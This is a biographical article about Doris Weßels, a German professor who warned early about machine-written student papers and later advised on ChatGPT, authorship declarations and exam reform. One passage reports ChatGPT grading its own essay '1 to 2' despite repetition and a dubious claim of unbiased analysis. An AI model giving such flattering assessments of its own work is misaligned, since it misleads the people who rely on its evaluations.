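# Doris Weßels: a professional biography of the German business informatics professor

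## Mathematics, industry and project management in Kiel, 1987 to 2018

Doris Weßels is a German business informatics specialist who was a professor at Kiel University of Applied Sciences from 1 September 2008 to 28 February 2025. She became known outside her field for warning German universities about machine-written student papers well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Bildung.Table, a German education newsletter, listed her among the ten leading figures in the science category of German-speaking education in 2024 and 2025. Its editors credited her with recognising early how much generative AI would change, as quoted in *Prof. Dr. Doris Weßels*, a profile on the website of Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, a German network for digital higher education.

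Weßels worked first on applied mathematics, then on information systems in companies, and then, until 2018, on the teaching of project management. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or program code on request, became part of her work only later. The kind that matters most for her career is the language model, a program that has learned to predict the next piece of a text and can therefore write text.

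### The discipline and the type of university

Business informatics (Wirtschaftsinformatik) lies between business administration and computer science. According to FH Kiel's *Institute for Business Information Systems*, students learn to plan, develop, use and evaluate a business's information and communication systems. Business informatics specialists may write software, but more typically they work out which system a company needs, how to introduce it and whether it helps people work better. Graduates go into consulting, IT project management, software architecture or data analysis. The university's English pages translate the subject's name in several ways, including "business IT", "information systems" and "information sciences".

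Kiel University of Applied Sciences, formerly Fachhochschule (FH) Kiel and now HAW Kiel, is a practice-oriented state university, separate from Kiel University (Christian-Albrechts-Universität). Several state engineering schools and technical colleges merged to form it on 1 August 1969, according to Academic Positions' *Fachhochschule Kiel*. In Germany, professors at universities of this type normally need about five years of professional practice, at least three of them outside higher education, in addition to a doctorate and publications. A long period in industry, which might count against a candidate elsewhere, is therefore part of the qualification.

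### From mathematics to a doctorate in economics

The dates of Weßels's career come from her CV on HAW Kiel's website, *Prof. Dr. Doris Weßels*. The English version is a rough translation, so its years are more reliable than its job titles. An older English CV from FH Kiel, *Prof. Dr. Weßels*, gives the same dates, but both presumably rely on Weßels's own account, so the older CV doesn't independently confirm them.

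Weßels completed a Diplom in mathematics at the University of Münster in July 1987, with business administration as a minor and computer science as an elective. The Diplom was then the standard German university degree, roughly at master's level. She stayed in Münster until 1989 as a research assistant at the Institute for Numerical and Instrumental Mathematics, working on a project of the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research. In 1988 and 1989 she also taught mathematics to civil engineers at the city's Fachhochschule, her first teaching at a university of applied sciences, some twenty years before she took up the chair in Kiel.

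Weßels changed subject in 1989, when she moved to the Institute for Finance and Investment at the University of Oldenburg. In May 1992 Oldenburg awarded her a Dr. rer. pol., the German doctorate in economics and related subjects. Her CV lists the thesis under an English title about modelling concepts for managing innovation prompted by environmental protection. Gabler, a business publisher in Wiesbaden, published the thesis the same year as *Betrieblicher Umweltschutz und Innovationen: Modellkonzepte und Realisierung* (roughly, "Environmental protection in companies and innovations: model concepts and implementation").

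The two titles certainly refer to the same work, but they differ by more than translation would explain, most likely because the book was retitled for publication. It has eight chapters and a little over 320 pages, including 26 pages of bibliography, and appeared as volume 113 of a series for new research in business administration. Weßels, a mathematician, earned her doctorate with this management research and left the university once she had it.

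### Twelve years in companies

From 1992 to 2000 Weßels worked for Norddeutsche Informations-Systeme GmbH, an information systems company, as a system consultant, project manager, product manager and sales representative. She thus gained experience of both the technical and commercial sides of the business. These eight years make up two thirds of her time in industry.

Around this time, for example, Weßels supported the shipbuilder HDW in an EU research project on electronic data interchange for the European maritime industry, run by a consortium of eleven members. In electronic data interchange, companies' computers exchange business documents in an agreed format, so that nobody has to retype an order or a parts list at the other end. Many suppliers contribute to each ship, which makes a shared format both valuable and hard to agree on. FH Kiel's *Prof. Dr. Weßels*, a list of her practical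 projects, gives the dates as 1979 to 1999. The first year must be a misprint, since Weßels did not finish her diploma until 1987. The simplest explanation would be that the last two digits of 1997 were swapped.

Weßels's next jobs were shorter and more commercial. Between 2001 and 2003 she was key account and business development manager at eMIS GmbH, a firm headquartered in North Carolina, and also ran an internal centre for customer business development at MobilCom Multimedia GmbH. In 2004 she worked in business coordination at HSH Nordbank, the regional bank of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein. By then she had worked outside academia for about twelve years, while the usual minimum for a professor at a university of applied sciences is three.

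### Back to teaching

Weßels returned to education in 2004 to teach business informatics at the Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein. It ran a Berufsakademie, a college where students alternate between classes and work at an employer. Both English CVs list her first post there as "Professor", which may not match the German title. She headed the business informatics programme from 2005 to 2008.

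For the academy she also supported two EU projects on vocational education. The first, in 2005 and 2006, dealt with cooperative teaching methods and e-learning for vocational teachers. The second, from 2007 to 2009, dealt with the accreditation of people who develop vocational curricula. Both concerned how teachers teach and what they need to do it, a subject she returned to much later in her work on AI.

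Weßels's commitment to project management also dates from these years and predates her Kiel chair. In 2006 she founded the Kiel regional group of the Deutsche Gesellschaft für Projektmanagement (GPM), the German project management association, and she stayed on as one of its leaders. Her own list of offices, FH Kiel's *Prof. Dr. Weßels* on committees and organisation, contains dozens of entries, many of them ordinary memberships. The GPM posts carried more responsibility. From June 2014 she led the association's national expert group on project management at universities with Harald Wehnes of Würzburg and Claudia Stöhler of Augsburg, and in the same year she sat on the jury of a German student prize for project management. She was also vice chair of Digitale Wirtschaft Schleswig-Holstein (DiWiSH), the association of the state's digital businesses, where she was responsible for exchange between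 companies and universities and for promoting young talent.

### Project management as a university subject

On 1 September 2008, Weßels became professor of business informatics in the business faculty in Kiel, focusing on project management. In this field, a project is a one-off undertaking with a goal, a budget and an end date, such as introducing new accounting software. Managing it means breaking the work into steps, assigning people and money to them, and noticing in time when the plan no longer fits.

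FH Kiel offered project management as a specialisation within its degrees. Weßels taught separate modules for business students and business informatics students, as well as a basic information systems course for business students. FH Kiel's lectures page, *Prof. Dr. Weßels*, contains her own long list of modules and events, with links to reports by partners and newspapers.

In some of these courses, students could earn a certificate from GPM as well as a grade. GPM belongs to the International Project Management Association (IPMA), which certifies project managers at four levels, from D (lowest) to A (highest). GPM's basic certificate comes before level D. From November 2015 Weßels offered a course for the basic certificate with the lecturers Ralf Wilkendorf and Jan Krueger. It took place during the university's interdisciplinary weeks, a period in each semester when students take courses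 outside their own subject. For level D the university relied on partners. Such certificates are useful because employers recognise them without knowing the Kiel curriculum. The certificates also tied the teaching closely to GPM, whose regional group Weßels helped to lead.

The master's module, Advanced Project Management, left more room for experiment, and its theme changed almost every time. In summer 2012 the students looked at the organisational structures of the future. Student teams from that course published a two-part analysis of staffing and qualification as a success factor in projects in the 2013 volume of GPM's journal *projektMANAGEMENT aktuell*. In summer 2014 the theme was the future of project work and knowledge work, and the students presented their results publicly in the university's senate hall on 20 June. The following summer, students compared the methods and tools of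 knowledge workers "today vs tomorrow". In winter 2017/18 students examined whether playful techniques get a project to its goal faster.

Course titles are limited evidence, but they suggest that Weßels was asking students how new tools change office work several years before language models made the question as urgent as it is now.

Between October 2010 and October 2014, the Kiel university took part in two German-Danish projects that also dealt with knowledge work, jointly named WIN-VIN and supported by EU regional funding. The Wissenschaftszentrum Kiel led them, and the other partners were a business agency in Kolding and the University of Southern Denmark. The first project was meant to help companies identify what their staff know and use it better, for instance before experienced people retire. The second was based on the claim that formal learning passes on only a third of knowledge,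 and was meant to develop and test informal ways of sharing the rest. The project description gives no evidence for that figure. Weßels ran two associated student research projects with her colleague Ute Vanini, in 2011 and 2013.

### The process management forum

Process management, the counterpart to project management, aims to describe and improve recurring work, such as handling an order from first enquiry to invoice. From 2008 the Kieler Prozessmanagementforum brought companies, associations and the university together once a year to discuss the subject. Weßels lists the forum under her module on information management, so it was part of the teaching as well as a regional conference.

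The forum's mottos give some idea of how its subject changed. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the forum offered inspiration for making use of the economic upturn, and in 2012 it offered orientation in a "jungle" of competing methods. In 2014 a post about the forum on the university's blog was titled "Roboter verkaufen Roboter - wo bleibt der Mensch?" (robots sell robots, and where does that leave people?). The forum celebrated its tenth edition in 2017, and the local newspaper *Kieler Nachrichten* reported on it on 16 December under a headline about glasses that help to build submarines. Automation and the role of people alongside it were thus topics at the forum well before Weßels began to work on AI.

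### Business ideas in three days

The third strand of the teaching was entrepreneurship. In its magazine *viel*, FH Kiel described it as established practice to introduce students early to start-up culture and support them with their business ideas. The InnovationCamps did this in a compact format, usually three days over or next to a weekend. Students from different subjects and universities worked in teams on ideas for a theme the organisers had set.

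Weßels developed the format with others. The applied informatics group at Kiel University and Campus Business Box, an association for student entrepreneurs, had started weekend events called "Webends", and FH Kiel joined them in summer 2010. Jens Langholz, a professor in Kiel, shared the project with Weßels, and the teaching team included Harm Brandt of Kiel University and Angela Mannitz and Anja Wiebusch of FH Kiel. Weßels lists eighteen InnovationCamps between autumn 2010 and November 2019, and two earlier events of the same kind.

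The themes were often local. The camp of 4 to 6 May 2012 was held in the Kiel district of Gaarden and was about the district itself. The camp of 4 to 6 May 2017, "Ocean of ideas", was about turning an idea into a maritime start-up. A camp in Lübeck from 16 to 18 November 2017 was about robotics and was called "R2-D2 sucht Arbeit" (R2-D2 is looking for work). Weßels's list does not show how many students came or whether any company grew out of a camp, so it is good evidence that the camps continued but weak evidence of their effect.

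Alongside the camps, Weßels and colleagues taught a module on social entrepreneurship, which applies start-up methods to social problems. In the winters of 2014/15 and 2016/17, bachelor's students of business and media learned to plan their own projects and carry them out with partners from the Kiel region. From 2015 to 2017, she also took part in a project that used funding from the Joachim Herz Foundation to bring the same approach into schools, with a training programme and a handbook of methods for teachers.

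Much of this teaching became compulsory in 2018. From that summer, a master's degree in business management included a compulsory module in project management and business informatics. From the winter of 2018/19, students of business management and business informatics had to take a final module on founding a company, which Weßels taught with Langholz, Wiebusch and Maria Laatsch. Also in 2018, her research shifted towards the processing of human language by computers.

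## From project management to machine-written text, 2018 to autumn 2022

According to HAW Kiel, Weßels dates her research on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to 2018, but no other evidence for that date has been found. Her earliest known publications on the subject are from 2020, though two papers from that year contain traces of work in late 2019. The reference list of one gives 19 October 2019 as the day she last checked OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-2, and the other contains a screenshot of a paraphrasing tool from 13 December 2019.

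Weßels does not explain what prompted the change in any interview found so far. If the 2018 date is right, it can't have been GPT-2, because OpenAI, the American organisation that later made ChatGPT, only announced that model in February 2019. Her students had been looking at the future of knowledge work for years, so moving on to software that writes was probably not a large step, though this is a guess.

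Weßels's focus changed gradually. In 2020 an author note still listed project management as the focus of her chair. By January 2023 the author note for one of her articles (Weßels, 2023) listed natural language processing as a second focus.

### Three ways to avoid writing a thesis

In 2020 Weßels wrote about machine-made student papers for two magazines aimed at German professors, a blog on digital higher education and a political foundation. She also wrote conference papers with Eike Meyer, her co-author on several later texts. In one of the magazine articles, *Original oder Plagiat?*, published in the June issue of *Forschung & Lehre*, she asked readers to imagine a student under heavy pressure who has to hand in a thesis but doesn't feel able to write it, and described what such a student could do.

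The traditional answer was to pay a ghostwriter. Weßels cited a 2019 report that listed seven agencies in the German-speaking market. One said it had more than 2,000 academic freelancers for Germany alone, and charged about 6,500 euros to write a 50-page thesis in economics or business within 14 days. Agencies usually promised customers their money back if the text failed a plagiarism check. In 2015, the managing director of the German association of university professors had unsuccessfully called for a new criminal offence of academic fraud.

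Rewriting an existing text was much cheaper. A student could take one, perhaps a friend's thesis from another university, and run it through translation and paraphrasing programs until the wording looked new. Weßels knew of no study that measured how common this was, though she assumed that the best tricks would spread quickly among students. In a conference paper in *AKWI Tagungsband 2020*, Meyer and Weßels (2020) explained why the method worked so well. Language programs of the time were bad at understanding context, but a paraphrasing tool hardly needs to understand it, since the user supplies a text that already makes sense.

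The last option was a text generator, which continues whatever the user has typed. Weßels judged that the results were not yet good enough for academic work but probably would be in the medium term, and text generators did later improve. Her main evidence was a spring 2019 book on lithium-ion batteries, for which a team at Goethe University Frankfurt had used a program to summarise current research. She also pointed to automated sports and news reports. She suspected that ghostwriting agencies were already using such tools, and Meyer and Weßels added that the agencies could lose business to the technology once their customers had it at home.

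Weßels reported a February 2020 survey of lecturers at more than 20 universities in Germany and Switzerland. Only about 60 percent of them had access to plagiarism software through their university. The lecturers considered this lack of access a failing and valued the software as a deterrent. Weßels gave no sample size and didn't explain how the survey reached its respondents, so the 60 percent figure is a rough indication at best.

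Meyer and Weßels cited a German research project from 2009 to 2012 that anonymously surveyed several thousand students and about 1,400 lecturers. Almost a fifth of the students had plagiarised at least once within six months, and 94 percent of the plagiarism went unnoticed. Many lecturers who had access to detection software didn't use it. Meyer and Weßels gave three reasons, based on their own experience and conversations with colleagues: the software means extra work, lecturers believe they would spot a copied text anyway, and a confirmed case leads to a dispute with the student, a legal procedure and sometimes a feeling of having supervised badly. One lecturer told them that finding plagiarism meant "stress". They thought the third reason was probably decisive, in which case better software alone would not have helped much.

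### The theory of superstructuralism

Later in 2020, Weßels wrote a short paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats. She had been a liaison lecturer for the foundation in Kiel since 2011. The paper is the most inventive of her early texts, because she let readers be fooled by the problem before she explained it.

The paper opens conventionally, with Weßels promising to analyse the gap between business and education using a theory called "superstructuralism" and to derive recommendations from it. The paper then defines the theory as the idea that we can recognise knowledge from the structure of our understanding of it. It presents H. J. H. H. van Gelder (1897-1979) as the theory's influential founder, with a portrait photograph, and mentions his classic monograph on cognitive structures and later scholars who took up his techniques.

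Then Weßels reveals that the theory, the man and the photograph are all fake. She made them in a few minutes with four online tools. One generates made-up words and their definitions, another makes portraits of people who don't exist, a third continues a text and the fourth translates.

Weßels tricks the reader again on the next page. She quotes a real definition of writing skills from a German society for the teaching of writing. The next paragraph calls these skills one of the main pillars of a degree and a predictor of career success, particularly of salaries, and cites five references. InferKit, a program that used GPT-2, wrote that paragraph and invented the references. Weßels had translated the real definition into English, entered it into the program and pressed the button for more text. InferKit handled only English, so its output must have been translated back.

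This second example is more worrying. Superstructuralism sounds odd on a second reading, whereas the claim about salaries could plausibly be true. But Weßels chose both examples herself and didn't test how many readers they fooled. They are also very short. A convincing paragraph is much easier to write than a convincing thesis, which fits her judgement in June that the generators weren't ready.

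Plagiarism software could not have caught either passage. Such software compares a text with a large store of existing texts and marks the parts that match, but a language model predicts its text piece by piece, so the resulting sentences usually exist nowhere else. Weßels called the InferKit paragraph a one-off and pointed out that it was not plagiarism in the usual sense. She also asked whether it belonged to the maker of the program, the program or the person who pressed the button, but had no clear answer.

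The references were a weak spot, though. They include a "Burgess" and, twice, a "Burgesses", and anybody who tried to look them up would have become suspicious. Matching software doesn't check references, and a lecturer with many papers to mark may not either. Meyer and Weßels also mentioned GLTR, a different type of program from researchers at Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which looks for signs of machine writing rather than for a matching source. They expected an arms race that would end with one AI system writing the student's paper and another grading it, and they noted that the US state of Utah already graded student essays by machine.

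### What universities could do about it

Weßels feared that universities' reputation would suffer if students could submit generated papers and lecturers passed them without noticing. She thought universities could slow or ban the tools only to a limited extent and should help shape the change. Later events support her view. *Blickpunkt KI-Leitlinien 2026* (2026), a review of German universities' AI guidelines by the network Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, treats the tools as widespread and permanent.

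Her specific remedies are more mixed. One was to have students time-stamp their drafts by registering each version with a service that stores its digital fingerprint in a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Many German universities already documented research projects in this way, and a lecturer could see that a thesis had grown over several months. But a time stamp shows only when a version existed, not who or what wrote it, so a student who pasted in generated text bit by bit would still get valid stamps. The method does little more than make it harder to produce a thesis overnight.

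Weßels also wanted universities to rebuild the teaching of writing from the ground up. She quoted the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that demanding thought is impossible without writing. If that is right, a student who skips the writing misses much of what the degree is for, whether or not anyone notices the cheating. Better teaching of writing would address that loss, but it takes a lot of staff time. Weßels complained that many universities were cutting their writing centres, and in the June article she had blamed mass teaching for how rarely lecturers see a student's text develop.

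The boldest idea came from the researcher Grant Jun Otsuki, who had published it in January 2020. He proposed that lecturers and students use AI together to produce a first draft, which the students would then continue on their own. This does nothing to prevent cheating at home, but it does show students what the tools are bad at. Of the three remedies, it needs the least revision now that most students have such tools.

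Weßels was early but not alone, as Otsuki's article also shows. She and her co-authors later cited two conference papers from 2019 on AI and academic integrity. In Germany, the plagiarism researcher Debora Weber-Wulff, a retired professor of media informatics in Berlin, has also worked on GPT models since 2020, according to her *Mensch oder Maschine?* (2024). Weßels stands out more for how persistently she raised the matter with German professors and university leaders than for being early.

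### Articles, an expert group and two studies

In 2021 Weßels reached a wider public. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* interviewed her for an article on plagiarism in August, and later that month *Die Zeit* published her guest article "Mein Co-Autor, die Maschine" (my co-author, the machine), according to HAW Kiel. In October she and four colleagues asked in a blog post who leads whom in science in the age of AI. She returned to that question years later under the term "AI leadership".

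Lecturers in the 2020 survey had valued plagiarism software as a deterrent. But in her December 2021 article *Verführerische Werkzeuge* in Forschung & Lehre, Weßels warned that students could now use similar checkers themselves while writing, and keep rewording a borrowed text until the checker found nothing. Other programs summarised sources that the student had not read, or suggested references to fit a finished sentence. Microsoft and Google were building text prediction into their ordinary word processors. Weßels concluded that papers graded mainly on work with the literature might not survive as a form of examination.

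From 2021 she also led a group on AI and academic writing at the KI-Campus, an online platform for AI courses and teaching material. The timing was good, since the federal and state governments had agreed in November 2020 to spend 133 million euros on AI in higher education. A funded pilot study on students' academic writing at universities in Schleswig-Holstein began on 5 November 2021. HAW Kiel lists the study as exploratory and gives no results.

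Meyer and Weßels also carried out a case study in Kiel. They wrote it up as a position paper, asking in the title whether language technology in academic writing brings "more motivation through inspiration". The paper appeared in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (Schmohl, Watanabe and Schelling, 2023). In 2020 Meyer and Weßels had written mostly about cheating, and now they were asking whether the same technology could help students who are stuck. Since they called the text a position paper, the case study presumably illustrates an argument more than it tests one.

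### Is machine-written text plagiarism?

Weßels worked on the question of definition with three specialists in writing and university teaching, Anika Limburg, Margret Mundorf and Peter Salden. Their article, *Plagiarismus in Zeiten Künstlicher Intelligenz*, appeared in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT.

They started by having an OpenAI model define plagiarism from a list of given terms, and labelled the answer as machine-written. The model's definition was close to the usual ones, describing plagiarism as the unauthorised use of other people's content or ideas without naming the source. They argued that unmarked AI text is not plagiarism by this definition, because the text is new and the provider, like a ghostwriter, allows customers to use it. Examination rules, however, require students to write their papers themselves, so a student could break the rules without plagiarising.

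The argument depends heavily on the word "unauthorised". In 2020, Meyer and Weßels had quoted a dictionary definition of plagiarism as passing off someone else's work or ideas as one's own, with or without permission. Under that definition, a ghostwritten paper is plagiarism, but it is unclear whether a program counts as "someone". Limburg and colleagues didn't settle this and called for a revised concept of plagiarism. The distinction matters less to an examination office whose rules forbid undisclosed help from both ghostwriters and programs.

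The article also contains a survey from autumn 2021. The four authors sent 21 questions to the members of the writing society that Weßels had quoted in 2020, and to a mailing list with more than 540 subscribers. They received 80 questionnaires, 66 of them complete. About half came from writing centre staff. The answers to the four main questions were as follows.

| Question about AI writing software | Yes | Partly | No | Unsure |
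|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it change the issue of plagiarism? | 34 | – | 6 | 23 |
| Does writing advice need a new direction? | 29 | – | 8 | 25 |
| Should universities work towards a ban? | 12 | 5 | 25 | 19 |
| Do the rules of good academic practice need changing? | 30 | – | 4 | 29 |

Supporters of a ban argued that students come to understand a subject partly by writing about it. Opponents replied that nobody could enforce a ban, that it might even make the tools more attractive, and that graduates would encounter them at work anyway. Some respondents wanted to allow AI for reflection but not in examinations.

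Limburg and colleagues didn't regard the sample as representative, and few people replied even compared with the size of the mailing list alone. Many respondents also rated their own knowledge of the tools as low. The figures in the last column may be the most telling, because between 31 and 46 percent of those who answered each question were unsure, even though they were specialists in academic writing. A companion article, Limburg, Lucht and colleagues (2022), in *Schreibzentrumsarbeit und Schreibdidaktik im Zeitalter der Digitalität*, used the same survey to discuss the effects on the teaching of writing.

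### A new declaration of authorship

German students usually sign a declaration of authorship (Eigenständigkeitserklärung), affirming that they wrote a paper themselves and named their sources. Weßels and her colleagues wanted to adapt it. In an interview in *Mehr Veränderung wagen*, Weßels (2024) dated their first concrete proposals to mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. The October article contains a full wording for the adapted declaration.

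Students would still confirm that they had marked all quotations and close paraphrases. They would also list every AI writing tool they had used, with its product name, its source, the functions they used and the extent of use. Tools that the examination office had put on a "whitelist" before the submission date would be exempt. Students would also affirm that they had worked independently throughout and had stayed in control of the tools.

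The proposal thus allowed powerful AI tools in student papers, provided that students disclosed them, and left open how lecturers should grade the result. This was a practical step when many lecturers had hardly heard of such tools, but it has weaknesses. Nobody can verify how much a student used a program, so honest students, who disclose the most, may be put at a disadvantage. The whitelist would need constant upkeep, especially once word processors contained the same functions, as Weßels had predicted the year before. It is also unclear what counts as staying in control, for example whether a student who asks for five versions of a paragraph and picks the best has done so.

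Universities later adapted their declarations, though this does not prove that the 2022 proposal influenced them. FernUniversität in Hagen (2025) included a model declaration in its AI recommendations. A supplementary statement from Universität Gießen is stricter than the 2022 proposal, since students affirm that they used no generative AI for the wording of their paper.

### The founding of VK:KIWA

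On 1 September 2022 Weßels and colleagues from several German universities founded a "virtual competence centre", a network now abbreviated as VK:KIWA, with the KI-Campus as associated partner. According to Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, the founders came from computer science, educational research and the teaching of writing.

Weßels described the centre as a novelty in Germany. The trade magazine Euro Security reported that its purpose was to analyse developments in AI-supported writing and educate people about them. Weßels also gave a political reason, saying that "language is power" and that Germany and Europe needed to pay more attention to AI that deals with language.

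The centre has changed its name as its subject has grown. At first the name referred to teaching and learning writing with AI. A later version began with "artificial intelligence and academic work", abbreviated KIWA in German. The present name is "Artificial Intelligence in Education, Science & the Workplace". The abbreviation still fits because the German words for science and the world of work start with W and A.

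## ChatGPT and national prominence, late 2022 to early 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Weßels had been warning about machine-written student papers for more than two years and had co-founded VK:KIWA three months earlier. By 4 December she was testing the program. The slides of her online lecture for HTWK Leipzig on 24 January 2023, *ChatGPT* (2023), include the task, which she took from *Zeit Online*. ChatGPT had to write 300 words on the dangers of text generators, open with an anecdote about Elon Musk, cite two opposing research papers and allude to The Simpsons, Marx and Hegel. It also had to invent a funny name for a government package against mass unemployment, and produced "Robo-Rettungsschirm", roughly "robot bailout fund". The text left out Musk and cited the two papers only as a study by OpenAI and a study by Facebook AI, so readers could not look them up.

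On 19 December she published a blog post with Margret Mundorf and Nicolaus Wilder, "ChatGPT ist erst der Anfang" (ChatGPT is only the beginning). She summarised it in a later lecture, also titled *ChatGPT*, at Kiel University on 15 June (Weßels, 2023). The three had argued that language models could help students order their ideas and improve their style, but could not currently replace thorough research, deep analysis or critical reflection. Later models took over a good deal of that work.

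### Ministries, committees and the Ethics Council

Three days after Leipzig, Weßels spoke to the school ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, using another set of slides called *ChatGPT* (2023). She was due to lecture online for alumni of Universität für Weiterbildung Krems in Austria on the evening of 25 April, according to the university's *ChatGPT und der Aufbruch in multimodale Welten* (2023). The next morning the education committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, met in Berlin to discuss ChatGPT. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 44. Sitzung* (2023) lists her as one of seven invited experts, and she was the only one from a university of applied sciences.

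She recommended that the committee set up a central task force on "AI education" to train teachers in every part of the education system. She also wanted German or European language models that schools and universities could use without breaking data protection law. Weßels repeated both recommendations to the German Ethics Council on 13 December (*Was können ChatGPT und Co*, 2023), which suggests that nobody had set up the task force by then.

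A second Bundestag committee, on digital affairs, held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, Weßels (2023) complained of low priority, slow decisions and scattered responsibilities, and called for a new cross-ministry unit to monitor generative AI and steer its development. She supported public funding for computing infrastructure but feared that the EU's AI Act would overregulate, and criticized its 144-page draft as hard to understand. The government could steer AI quickly under a less restrictive law, but she didn't explain how much control it should have.

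Two of her answers went well beyond education. OpenAI had said that its new model, GPT-4, was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. Weßels said that what counts as disallowed depends on the values and culture of providers and users. She proposed test scenarios that a society accepts, but did not say who would write them. Asked what would come next, she named AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and warned that they would make human control harder. Her example, AutoGPT, was still an experiment. Agents became a main subject of her work three years later.

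Her audience at home grew too. On 8 October 2024, Weßels gave the keynote at a teaching day of Lübeck's two universities. She spoke about a joint AI strategy for teaching at all the universities in Schleswig-Holstein (Weßels, 2024, *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft echte Bildung*).

### An essay and its grade

Weßels's best-known text from these months is *Meilenstein der KI-Entwicklung?*, published in the January 2023 issue of Forschung & Lehre. She wrote that her world had felt different since 30 November. OpenAI had merely put a slightly modified version of GPT-3, a language model available since 2020, into a chat window that anyone could use free of charge, but what it could do surprised even IT experts.

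The article reproduces a test from 10 December 2022, in which Weßels asked ChatGPT for an essay on what generative AI would mean for university teaching and research. She then gave the essay back to ChatGPT and asked it for a detailed assessment, with a school grade from 1 (very good) to 5 (fail) for each of four criteria: correctness of the statements, structure and argument, discussion and reflection, and language. ChatGPT commented on each criterion but gave only an overall grade, "1 to 2".

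The assessment was generous, since the essay's last paragraph mostly repeats the earlier ones. The program also rated the essay's statements as correct and up to date, although one of them was that generative AI can improve research through unbiased and objective analysis. Weßels herself listed bias among the technology's limitations when she spoke to the Ethics Council a year later. A single trial of a program marking its own work can't show how well it would mark student papers, and Weßels said that automatic grading was still in its infancy.

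Weßels concluded that if students have AI write their papers and lecturers have AI mark them, the whole procedure becomes "grotesque", because only two AI processes are still interacting. Students could make it worse by having AI apply the marking criteria first and revising the text until it got the grade they wanted. She and Eike Meyer had predicted much the same in 2020, but now anyone could try both the writing and the marking in one chat window. The procedure is absurd because the grade no longer measures anything the student has learned, even if the AI marks perfectly.

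Weßels did not reject machine marking outright. In *Die Transformation der Hochschulprüfungen*, a keynote for Hochschule Osnabrück on 24 November (Weßels, 2023), she cited research from the University of Passau that found GPT-4 had the potential to grade consistently. Consistency is a modest standard, since a program that gave every essay a "1 to 2" would meet it. She also asked whether such programs should be allowed to give grades at all. Six days before the keynote, she had built her own grading bot and uploaded a marking scheme from Frankfurt for it.

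### Four forecasts

Weßels ended the January article with forecasts for university teaching. She expected chatbots to become personal learning companions adapted to each student. By 2025 students had widely adopted them. Hochschule Darmstadt's *Mehr als 90% der Studierenden nutzen KI-basierte Tools wie ChatGPT fürs Studium* (2025) reports a survey of 4,910 students across Germany, in which the share using AI tools for their studies had risen from 63 percent in 2023 to more than 90 percent. CHE (2025), a German higher education think tank, found that about two thirds of students used AI tools at least weekly and a quarter daily. In a project at the Technical University of Munich's management school, IHF (2025), Bavaria's institute for higher education research, found that three quarters of students considered generative AI a helpful study companion.

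These figures support the forecast, although students also use the tools for searches and translations, which is not tutoring. A companion can also do too much of the work. Münzer, Go and Paaßen (2026) argue in *Gefährdet generative KI die digitale Autonomie im Studium?* that intensive use can impair basic academic skills, and that freedom to use AI without rules is not the same as digital autonomy. Weßels had listed loss of skills as a risk by December 2023, but the forecast mentions only the companion.

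She also expected papers that merely describe and combine existing literature to become less important, and oral exams, supplemented by AI "test bots", to become more common. Her reasoning has held up. In Britain, 94 percent of students now use generative AI to support assessed work, according to EdCentral's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (2026), so a literature summary is weak evidence that the student did the reading. Figures on use don't show whether universities have responded with more oral exams. Scheduling is an obvious obstacle, because each oral exam needs its own appointment, while examiners can grade papers when they have time. In *KI-Nutzung im Studium*, a report from Vienna's business university, students surveyed by Martinetz were still asking for teaching and exams to adapt to reality.

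For the written papers that remained, Weßels predicted that lecturers would mark the writing process as well as the result. The process mark would cover the research design and the student's choice of tools, including AI. In Osnabrück she gave a worked example of this and recommended that lecturers adjust the weights to each case.

| Part of the mark | What counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Research design | 12.5% |
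| Process | Sensible use of IT and AI tools | 12.5% |
| Product | The written paper | 25% |
| Presentation | The talk and the student's defence of the work | 50% |

Only a quarter of the grade would depend on the text itself. The process mark is the weak part, since a language model can also write a convincing account of how a student chose a method. The defence is much harder to fake, and it fits the forecasts about both process and oral exams. The new declarations of authorship are a small step in the same direction when they require students to disclose their tools, but they do not award marks for using those tools well.

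Her last forecast was that lecturers would come to design physical and virtual learning spaces, guide students and arrange the social side of learning. In January 2023 her example of a virtual space was the metaverse. By November she spoke more broadly of extended reality and added that lecturers would coordinate learning bots. By December she had made such a bot for project management. Few of her colleagues seem to have gone as far. The Munich survey found that courses seldom included generative AI, and IHF (2026) still describes a limited range of AI training at universities, which students rated 2.7 out of 5. She may be right that lecturers ought to take on this role, but her prediction that they would was early at best.

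### Would web search end invented facts?

In the January article, Weßels also wrote that WebGPT, an OpenAI research prototype with built-in web search, could eliminate ChatGPT's frequent false statements, which specialists call hallucinations.

The search function arrived within weeks. In Leipzig, Weßels showed perplexity.ai and YouChat. Microsoft connected its search engine Bing to OpenAI's technology in February 2023, and OpenAI announced a browsing plugin for ChatGPT in March. But in December she still listed hallucinations as a limitation. The German higher education research centre DZHW (2025) likewise describes language models as designed to write text that fits the context and reads correctly but isn't necessarily true. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots with a search function, because it describes the models themselves.

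Search reduced the problem by giving the model better material, but it did not end it, because the model still composes the answer by prediction and can misread a page or add something that isn't on it. Weßels's hope had been reasonable, and she had qualified it with "could".

### Goals before exams

In spring 2024 the magazine *Die Neue Hochschule* interviewed Weßels about why universities were so slow. She said many had reacted to ChatGPT by asking which forms of examination still "worked", as though exams were an end in themselves. She wanted universities to first review their educational goals in light of the skills graduates will need, then design curricula and teaching to reach those goals, and only then choose exams.

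The order matters because the same tool can be a problem in one course and part of the subject in another. An exam has to exclude AI if the goal is to learn to build an argument unaided, but it may not have to if the goal is to produce a reliable market analysis. A lecturer who begins with the exam will probably look for a format that AI can't handle yet, and will have to look again when the next model comes out.

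Weßels thought that lecturers would join in once they saw how much tedious routine work the tools could save them, and that compulsory training would achieve little. University leaders seemed to her to have an unspoken fear that if learning bots took over part of the teaching, a campus university would begin to resemble a distance university and have to compete with private and distance universities that adapt faster. She offered no evidence for this, and leaders may also have hesitated for more practical reasons, such as money or unclear law.

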